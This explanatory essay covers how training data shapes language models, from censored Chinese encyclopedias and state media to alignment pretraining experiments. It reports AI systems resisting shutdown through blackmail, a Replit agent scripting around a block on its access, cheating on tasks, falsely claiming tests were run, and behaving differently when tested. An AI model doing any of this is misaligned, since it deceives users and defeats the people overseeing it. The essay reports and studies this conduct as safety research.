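In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared what software learns from two Chinese encyclopedias. China's government does not control Chinese-language Wikipedia but has blocked all of it in mainland China since May 2015. Baidu Baike, run by the search company Baidu, reviews every edit before publishing it and makes editors register their real names. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, editors may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", about the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

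After an earlier block in 2005, even contributors outside mainland China added less to Chinese Wikipedia, apparently because they had lost many of their readers. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so developers who needed a lot of Chinese text had a good reason to use the censored source.

Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that software learns from nearby words. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can measure whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos".

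The table shows the differences between the two encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's. The first column of results uses words that match the Communist Party's propaganda, and the second uses a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

| Subject | Stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline | Positive versus negative words in general |
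|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

In Baidu Baike, democracy had less favourable associations on both measures. Freedom was closer to chaos and decline there, but its associations with negative words in general were about the same in both encyclopedias.

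The last row is surprising because dissidents came out worse on one measure and better on the other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for software to learn strong associations. Wikipedia is much smaller than Baidu Baike, but it had more pages linking to two thirds of the 18 people they checked. So when censors remove a subject, a model may learn very little about it rather than a hostile view of it.

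To see whether the differences mattered in practice, Yang and Roberts trained three types of program to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained each type on the same labelled headlines, using embeddings from either Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program, but the mistakes were different. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three types rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. They also rated headlines about democracy more negatively, although for one type the difference was not quite statistically significant. Ratings of headlines about surveillance or the Communist Party itself differed little.

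In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human raters labeled the headline positive, and so did a program using word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The same program labeled it negative when it used embeddings trained on Baidu Baike. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the slant.

The experiment shows that the choice of encyclopedia changed the programs' mistakes, but it can't show how much of this came from censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them. Yang and Roberts acknowledge this, and point out that censorship itself affects who becomes an editor, what editors know and what they are willing to contribute.

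### Is state media in the training data?

Yang and Roberts later worked with five other researchers on a much larger project. The resulting paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), reports six studies.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese web documents and state-coordinated articles | 1.64% of the documents overlapped substantially | Descriptive |
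| 2 | Commercial models' completions of state phrases and ordinary phrases | Models completed 3% to almost 10% of state phrases | Descriptive |
| 3 | A model with and without extra state-scripted news | More pro-government answers almost 80% of the time | Causal, for one small model |
| 4 | Answers to the same questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answers more favourable 75.3% of the time | Causal for language, correlational for state media |
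| 5 | The same comparison with real users' questions | Same direction in every model | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Answers about 37 countries in their own languages and English | More favourable where the press was less free | Correlational |

For the first study, the researchers collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that seemed to follow government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents shared enough five-word sequences with an article to count as a match. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name.

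Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have most of the matching text. The sites with the most matches also included those of a biotech company and a machinery maker. Waight and colleagues think most of the matches arose because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. People may repeat this wording out of fear, habit or convenience, but the data don't show which.

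Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a training corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts Wikipedia pages by their web address, so it misses copies on other sites. A fairer comparison, which searches for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state-coordinated articles, still gives a large ratio of about 12.

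Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so the second study looked for signs of memorization. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

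Memorization explains the models' correct completions of state phrases better than predictable endings do, because in a sample of the corpus, only 6% of the state phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. Memorization shows that the models had seen the phrases in training, but not that the phrases changed their answers to political questions.

Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, complete more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, allowed longer answers, and counted a match anywhere in the answer as a success.

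### Adding state media to a model

The third study is the only one in which researchers changed a model's training data. They continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The first copy was trained on scripted news articles. The second was trained on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages that did not overlap with state-coordinated media. The researchers then gave all three copies, and a fourth trained on none of these texts, the same post-training, mostly in English.

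The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the version trained on no extra text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure shows how often the model's answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

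Some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called China an autocratic state.

All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable overall, so part of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted articles had the strongest effect. The researchers can attribute the rest of the shift to scripting with more confidence because the other newspaper articles covered similar topics in the same years. Even the ordinary web pages are not a neutral baseline, since most of their writers presumably worked under censorship too.

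The model was trained on at most 512 tokens from each of the 6,400 articles, or about 3.3 million tokens in total, which would be one part in 6.7 million of a corpus the size of *K2-Horizon*'s. The result doesn't show that so little text could change a commercial model, because the articles were the last text Llama was trained on before post-training, and later training data tends to influence models more. Llama's training data also included little other Chinese text to balance the articles. The result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1, but that experiment also added the articles at the end.

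### The same question in two languages

The added articles affected Llama's answers most when the question was in Chinese. If commercial models have also learned from Chinese state media, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on average for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. With AI models as evaluators, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger of each company's two models had the higher figure.

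The fifth study repeated the comparison with real questions, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a separate sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users had asked for new text, such as school essays or documents for work. A slant in the model's answers could therefore enter people's own writing.

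The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country, in its own language and in English. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language were usually more favourable to the country and its institutions than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

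Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared, the companies had retired most of the models it covered, so the researchers repeated their tests on newer ones. In Good Authority, they report the same relationship for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, the original 37 plus China. *Cross-National Audit* notes that the repeat left out questions that a model refused to answer. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%, so its result reflects only the questions it answered.

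### Other explanations for the difference

Because translation could make an answer sound warmer or colder, the researchers translated every answer into the other language and had evaluators compare each pair in both languages. If translation distorted answers in general, it should also have affected questions about other subjects, but the research assistants found almost no difference there.

Cultural difference is harder to rule out. People may write more warmly about their own country without being forced to, and the third study found that ordinary Chinese web pages also made a model more favourable. But if national pride were the whole explanation, answers in Norwegian and Estonian should also have been more favourable to Norway and Estonia than answers in English, and they were not. Pride could still be stronger in countries with less press freedom, perhaps partly because of state media.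 The sixth study can't separate genuine support for a government from praise written under pressure.

Countries with little press freedom also differ from free ones in wealth and in how much text their languages contribute to a corpus. A model trained on little Turkmen text might give bland, positive answers by default. But Estonian and Icelandic also have few speakers, and the pattern did not appear for Estonia or Iceland. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers about China were somewhat warmer in languages from less free countries. Using Spanish instead of English as the comparison language made little difference.

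Post-training is the most serious alternative explanation. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. A Chinese developer has to satisfy Chinese regulators, so this probably reflects more than the text available for pretraining. American companies have no obvious reason to teach their models to praise the Communist Party in Chinese. But if most of their post-training is in English, whatever balance it adds may carry over poorly to other languages. In the third study, translating the post-training examples into Chinese reduced the effect of the scripted news, which offers some support for this idea.

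The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides evidence that developers' choices matter too. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. They refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% about freer ones. The board sent its requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. It says the difference could be due to training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination.

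The differences between models point to post-training as a cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write three of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping, whereas Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the political requests. Two models from one company presumably learned from similar text, so training data alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Refusing to write a flyer may also have a different cause from praising a government.

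Together, the six studies are good evidence that state control of the media affects commercial models through their training data. The size of the effect is less certain, because the controlled experiment used a small model that was trained on the state's articles last, and the tests on commercial models couldn't separate the effect of state control from other differences between two languages.

### What carries over to machine readers?

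Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject and phrases its main ideas consistently. They also expect more influence when the text is in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country.

They tested part of this idea with childhood vaccine schedules from 59 countries. The models usually gave the US schedule, whatever the language. But when a country's recommendation differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the country's own timing if nearly all speakers of the language lived there. The estimated rate was 16.8% for a country with 98% of the speakers and 8% for one with 60%. Consistent official text, such as a health ministry's schedule, can therefore influence a model without any pressure on other writers.

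An AI judge would affect a corpus differently from a state that orders hundreds of newspapers to print the same article. People who fear an AI judge would each delete a post, leave out a criticism or choose a milder word, usually without knowing what others had done. The corpus would therefore contain few repeated phrases for a model to memorize. Writers would also disagree about how the judge evaluates text, so their changes might not all shift the text in the same direction.

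The effect would probably be weaker in English than in a language like Turkmen. English-speaking critics live in many countries and write for many readers, so if one writer leaves out a point, others may make it. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can prevent that.

Still, removing texts can change the balance of a corpus more than adding the same number. In the earlier example of 40 critics and 60 supporters of a policy, the critical share falls to 25% if 20 critics go silent. A government that left the critics alone would have to add 60 supportive texts to get the same share. If only ten of the 100 texts were critical and half of those disappeared, the government would have to add 90 texts to match the effect. Self-censorship could therefore matter most for opinions that were already rare.

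This arithmetic covers only the balance of opinion. A model also learns the slogan itself from the 60 copies, but it learns nothing from the 20 missing posts, so it may end up with less information about the subject, as with the dissidents in Baidu Baike.

The share of text affected can vary widely by subject, whether the pressure comes from a state or an AI judge. State-coordinated wording appeared in less than 2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX but in up to 24% of those naming particular leaders or institutions. If fear of an AI judge changed 1% of documents overall, the effect could be negligible for most subjects but substantial for one where nearly every writer expects to be judged. Pressure from either source could also affect models without anyone intending it. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models.

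The six studies provide only indirect evidence about the effect of silence. A country with little press freedom promotes official text and suppresses criticism, and many of its writers censor themselves, as the surveys of Weibo users suggest. The differences between languages in the last three studies could come from any of these. The controlled experiment isolates only the effect of adding text. To test the effect of fear, researchers could take one corpus, delete or soften a random share of its critical documents, and train the same model on both versions. Researchers have already run similar controlled experiments with text about AI.

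Company reports may be the closest parallel to state media. Companies adjusted their wording to the same 2011 word list, and much of what the public knows about a company's problems comes from the company itself. A model trained on those reports could learn a milder account of business trouble, with few other texts to correct it. By contrast, if a Hacker News commenter softens an opinion about a programming language, a model can still learn from many other people's arguments about that language.

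## Would writing meant to please AI change a model's values?

The scripted news that Waight and colleagues added to Llama changed how the model described a government. Text about AI could also change how a model behaves, because the model might learn to act like the AIs described in it.

People who want to please a machine reader could praise AI and not mention its failures. They might hope for favours, as Cowen does when he suggests being nice to AIs, or fear that an AI judge will hold a complaint against them. They could also present themselves as better than they are without writing about AI at all, much as job applicants called themselves more analytical when they expected an AI assessor.

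A model that learned from praise of AI might repeat the opinion that AI is trustworthy, or it might learn to predict that AIs behave well and then behave that way itself. It might also learn less about how AIs fail. Text in which people flatter themselves could give the model more considerate people to imitate, but could also teach it that people rarely lie or make mistakes. How people portray themselves may matter a good deal because, according to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, AI assistants behave in human-like ways largely by default, without developers having to train them to.

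### Self-fulfilling misalignment

When a prompt describes an AI about to be shut down, a base model predicts what comes next from the stories and articles in its training data, and in many of them the AI resists. The tendency to predict resistance might survive post-training. AI researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for cases where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users because its training text describes AIs doing so. If this happens, text about well-behaved AIs should likewise make a model behave better.

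In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both directions by training language models from scratch on text that differed mainly in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, learned from 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and cost about $35,000 to train. The baseline model learned from ordinary web text. For another model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most of the text about AI, along with text about evil robots and similar characters. They replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of the remaining text.

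Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. Each document, written in a format such as a news article, lecture transcript or film summary, shows an AI facing a choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents, while in the other's it behaves well and the document explains why.

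To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, by generating no documents about them.

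| Text about AI in training | Main questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
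| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, reducing misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the main questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones, so the model had not just memorised what to do in particular situations. Removing text about AI helped less. Bad examples throughout training raised misaligned choices on the main questions only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the held-out ones.

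Each question had two options, so a model with no idea how an AI behaves would score about 50%, and the baseline was not far from that. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The baseline had the strongest bias toward choosing an option by its position, so part of the gap between it and the model without AI text may have nothing to do with what either had learned about AI. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each corpus. These problems could hardly explain a score as low as 9%, but the evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse is less secure.

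### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, which included safety examples. The model trained on good examples throughout still made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the baseline. With a prompt that described them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the rates were 9% and 34%.

Post-training sometimes worsened the results, raising the rate from 6% to 24% in the model that had received good examples only in midtraining. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users with harmful requests, whereas the test is about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power.

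The results for bad examples are stranger. After post-training, the model given them throughout did better than the baseline, at 27%, while the model given them only in midtraining did worse, at 45%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct, as other researchers have found with toxic text. If they are right, hostile writing about AI does little harm when spread through a huge pretraining corpus, but could do more in midtraining.

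These questions cover only a narrow part of a model's values. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire and found minimal differences on the five broad traits psychologists use, such as agreeableness. Before post-training, the model with good examples scored lower than the baseline on psychopathy and on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. Post-training removed most of that difference.

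Not every kind of friendly text about AI worked, either. In a separate comparison, the researchers used older fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The targeted good examples worked much better than the fiction, even though they came to about 500 million tokens and the fiction came to 881 million. Most of a story is about plot and other characters, and a small model may not connect a friendly companion with a decision about deceiving its developers. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that the targeted documents resembled the test, which may be the main reason they worked.

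### A larger model and more realistic tests

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. After pretraining, they trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the good examples and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, about 340 million tokens each. A third copy skipped this step. All three then received the same reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems in maths, programming and other subjects.

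On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. However, the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and all three copies scored much better. The gaps narrowed further on the held-out questions.

The pattern did not hold across seven tests of chat behaviour. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, and another gave the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone. On five of the seven, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same. The copy trained on good examples behaved better on the blackmail test, but the other did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On every test, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither.

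In the final tests, the models acted as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. They had opportunities to break rules secretly or to cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about AI misalignment make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, and that later training then corrects bad behaviour more efficiently. If so, whether people write about AI misconduct at all would matter more than whether they write about it kindly or harshly.

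### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Both found that the documents changed answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. Only the OpenAI team checked whether the change carried over to realistic tasks, which were too hard for the small models that Tice and colleagues trained. The rewritten fiction and the personality questionnaire in the earlier study also suggest that the effect is narrow.

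Some of the disagreement may come from how the teams used the documents. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents across pretraining and midtraining, roughly 16 times as many as the OpenAI team used in midtraining alone. In the earlier study, good examples added only in midtraining also lost more of their effect during post-training. But when Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the rate afterwards was 15%, almost as low as with good examples throughout, so late insertion can't be the whole explanation.

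Post-training also differed. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's reasoning training relied on it heavily and could have overwritten what the models learned from the documents. The OpenAI team also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so its post-training had no examples that might have reinforced it. Finally, OpenAI's models reasoned before they answered, whereas the small models picked a letter immediately and couldn't reconsider a first association. Nobody has changed these features one at a time in the same model, so we can't tell which matters most.

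Both kinds of documents may also teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it. The model might then behave differently during tests, much as people may write differently when they expect an AI to read their work. The OpenAI team warns that such a model could score better without being better aligned.

### Documents that explain the reasons

Anthropic had more success training Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In 2025, it had reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

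Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI stayed calm, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. None were about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That training aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's aimed at solving problems, which may be one reason the results differ.

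Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on situations like those in the tests. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines to do something unethical reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts reasoned more about its ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training this close to the test did not improve the models' results on separate audits of their behaviour. Models trained on a much smaller set of transcripts, in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas, did as well on the tests and better on a broad assessment.

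This suggests that a model learns more from an explanation of why an action is right than from another example of the action. A compliment added to a post about AI provides neither. The thoughtful advice people give each other online about ethical dilemmas might influence a model even though it never mentions AI. But Anthropic's transcripts were chat examples that Claude had rewritten to match its constitution, so we can't assume that an ordinary advice forum would have the same effect.

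Kutasov and colleagues don't know why the stories worked. They think the portrayal of good mental health mattered, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. If so, friendlier public writing about AI could have some influence. The rewritten fiction in Tice and colleagues' study is evidence against this, although those models were much smaller.

Even Anthropic's training has not made its models reliably well behaved. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026). He also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If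 specialists who choose every document often get narrow results, a vague change of tone across the web seems unlikely to do better.

### Does post-training matter more?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's AI secretly pursues its own goals. Some critics told the project that such stories could cause the misalignment they warn about. The project replied, in a blog post written when Claude 4 was current, that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training.

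Its main example was Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained, although the training corpus contained a lot of science fiction about hostile machines. The model also seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write online care less about.

The project expects post-training to matter even more as companies use a growing share of their computing power to reward models for solving problems. A model trained this way may come to value success above its instructions, whatever its corpus contained about AI. In one case the project describes, an AI agent at the software company Replit edited a file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it.

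It also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents describing how often Claude cheats on its tasks. The model then cheated more, but post-training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the effect.

But post-training can't cover every situation. A commenter on the project's post suggested that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on the characters it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues came to a similar view when they investigated the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the blackmail scenario the model worked as an agent with tools. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. We would expect this if the model had learned good behaviour as part of Claude's character and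 associated other AIs with worse behaviour.

Claude 4 is therefore evidence that pretraining still matters where post-training has gaps, and that developers can close a gap once they find it, since 3 million tokens of advice transcripts were enough to nearly eliminate this misbehaviour. If so, public writing about AI would matter mostly in situations that developers haven't thought of, which tests are also unlikely to cover.

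The AI Futures Project also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". Alexander said much the same about his own essays, and both are probably right about a single writer. But an audience effect could change the writing of millions of people. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed 9.3% of their pretraining text. If people changed a tenth of the removed text, they would alter just under 1% of the corpus, about the same share as the synthetic documents. This comparison exaggerates the influence of those changes, because a filter based on a list of terms also removes pages that barely discuss AI, and presumably few of the other pages it removes describe an AI making a moral choice.

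Developers could also outweigh whatever the public does. According to the project, developers could leave stories about misaligned AI out of the corpus or add a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. Either would be easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the risks. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good stories would work better than removing bad ones, at least on questions similar to the stories.

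### How nervous writers differ from planned documents

All of these experiments used documents that researchers had designed to teach a model how AIs behave. Someone who wants to stay on good terms with AI is more likely to write that ChatGPT patiently helped them with a tax form. A model could learn from many such posts that people like ChatGPT, but the posts contain little about what an AI does when it could gain something by deceiving its user.

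The change would also be spread across many subjects. One person might drop a joke about killer robots from a film review, and another might soften a complaint about a chatbot that invented a legal case. Tice and colleagues came closest to testing such a diffuse change with their rewritten fiction, but every story still included an AI that behaved well.

Fear would also lead people to leave out criticism of AI, whereas most of the experiments added text. The experiment with the filtered model is only a partial exception, because the filter removed praise, criticism and neutral information about AI together. A corpus missing only the criticism would still contain plenty of text about AI, most of it favourable, and nobody has tested what a model would learn from that.

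Nobody has tested the effect of people flattering themselves in their writing either. The synthetic documents varied how AIs behave, not how people describe themselves. If a model learns much of its character from human writing, training on text in which people present themselves at their best might make it kinder. It might equally learn to hide its mistakes, because people who write this way rarely mention their own.

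A model could also learn why people write politely. Its training data would probably include Cowen's advice and the arguments about it, so it might predict flattery when a writer expects an AI reader and blunter language when the writer expects only friends to read. The model would then learn more from the praise about the writers than about AI. Worse, it might adopt the same strategy and flatter whoever evaluates it.

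To test the effect of tone, researchers could train otherwise identical models, some on real posts about AI and others on politer versions that describe the same events. Given what the OpenAI team found, multiple-choice dilemmas would not be enough to compare the models, so researchers would also need to give them realistic tasks and factual questions about how AIs fail.

### When politer text could help

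Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which an AI learns that its developer plans to replace it. The AI resists in 600 of them, mostly science fiction and jokes, and cooperates in the other 400. A base model that reproduced these proportions would predict resistance 60% of the time.

Now suppose that writers who want to please AI replace 300 of the hostile passages with ones in which the AI considers resisting, decides that deceiving the people who rely on it would be wrong, and helps with the handover. Resistance falls to 30%, and post-training starts with a model that already leans towards cooperation. If the developer doesn't think to train the model for this situation, the model has a better character to fall back on.

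The corpus loses little knowledge, because the hostile passages were fiction and didn't record anything a real AI had done. The new passages still describe the temptation, as do many of the good examples in the study by Tice and colleagues. They also give a reason for rejecting it, which mattered in Anthropic's experiments. But if the writers had only added a respectful dedication to each story, the AI would still resist in 60% of them.

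### When lost criticism could hurt

Real failures can look rarer than they are if people don't report them. Suppose 100 programmers have used an AI agent, and in 20 cases the agent said it had tested a program when it had not. If everyone posts an honest account, 20% of the accounts describe a false report. If 15 of those 20 programmers keep quiet because they worry that an employer's screening software will penalize them for complaining about AI, only 5 of the remaining 85 accounts, or about 6%, describe one.

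A model trained on these accounts might too readily accept another agent's work when asked to check it. Its training data would also include fewer examples of how programmers caught the agent's false claims, for instance by noticing that a test it claimed to have run had left no log.

People can leave out their own faults in the same way. If writers stop admitting that they hid a mistake from their boss or misled a customer, a model will have fewer first-hand accounts of how ordinary people come to deceive one another. It might then miss signs of deception when a user describes a colleague's odd behaviour. Novels, news and court records would still cover dishonesty, but they favour dramatic cases over the small evasions that people confess on forums.

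It is unclear whether this lack of knowledge would also make a model behave worse. The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. But Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about what leads an AI to deceive people, and think this may be why good examples worked better than filtering. In the OpenAI team's chat tests, even the copy trained on bad examples did at least as well as the copy trained on neither good nor bad examples, which also hints that documents about misconduct can be useful.

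A developer can write some of the missing text itself. Tice and colleagues found that examples of good behavior worked about as well with a filtered corpus as with an unfiltered one, so a model can learn about temptation from invented stories even if the public stops discussing it. Accurate reports of real failures are harder to replace, because a developer can't describe a failure it doesn't know about.

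## Would the feedback make models and writing less diverse?

If models influence the writers whose text trains later models, variety might shrink a little with each cycle, or it might fall once and then hold steady. A simple calculation shows what the outcome would depend on.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that every writer's opinion on some subject is a number. The average opinion is 0, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. A share *a* of the writers, drawn evenly from all opinions, believes that AI readers prefer the opinion *m*. Each of these writers moves a fraction *k* of the way towards *m*, and the others write as before. Then

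new mean = *akm*

new variance = (1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *k*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)(*km*)²

The first term of the variance comes from the writers who did not adapt, and the second comes from those who did, whose writing now varies less. The third comes from the gap between the two groups' averages.

| What writers do | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 0 | 1 |
| 30% move halfway towards an ideal at 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
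| 30% move halfway towards an ideal at 3 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Everyone moves halfway towards an ideal at 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Nobody adapts, but half of those more than 1 from the mean stop writing | 0 | 0.71 |

If only some people adapt, an ideal close to the average opinion makes the population more alike, while a distant one splits it into those who adapt and those who don't. With these values of *a* and *k*, the variance rises once the ideal is more than about 2.1 from the mean. If everyone adapts, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value wherever the ideal is. Some of the strongest pressure to conform could therefore make a corpus look more varied until nearly everyone adapts.

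The last row assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. Only 16% of the writers stop in this case, but the variance falls further than when 30% of writers move towards an ideal at 1, because those who stop contribute most to the spread.

Now suppose that the ideal is the current average, perhaps because people take a chatbot's typical answer as a sign of what AI likes. If 30% of writers move halfway towards it, the variance falls from 1 to 0.775. The later variance depends on the opinions the next generation starts with. If they come entirely from the narrowed text, the variance shrinks by the same proportion each round, to about 0.28 after five. If new writers start from the original spread, it stays at 0.775 in every round. If half of each generation starts from the original spread and the rest from the narrowed text, the variance settles at about 0.63. If only a tenth starts from the original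 spread, it settles at about 0.26.

The case where each generation knows only the narrowed text is extreme, because people also get their opinions from jobs, families and illnesses. It is more plausible for subjects that most people only read about, such as a foreign government.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

The theory of performative prediction deals with models that change the data they will later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to such changes is to retrain the model on new data, and the theory describes where repeated retraining leads.

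The feedback may lead to a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data and the model's error has a suitable mathematical shape. The error of large neural networks does not have that shape, so the theorem does not guarantee that language models will reach a stable point.

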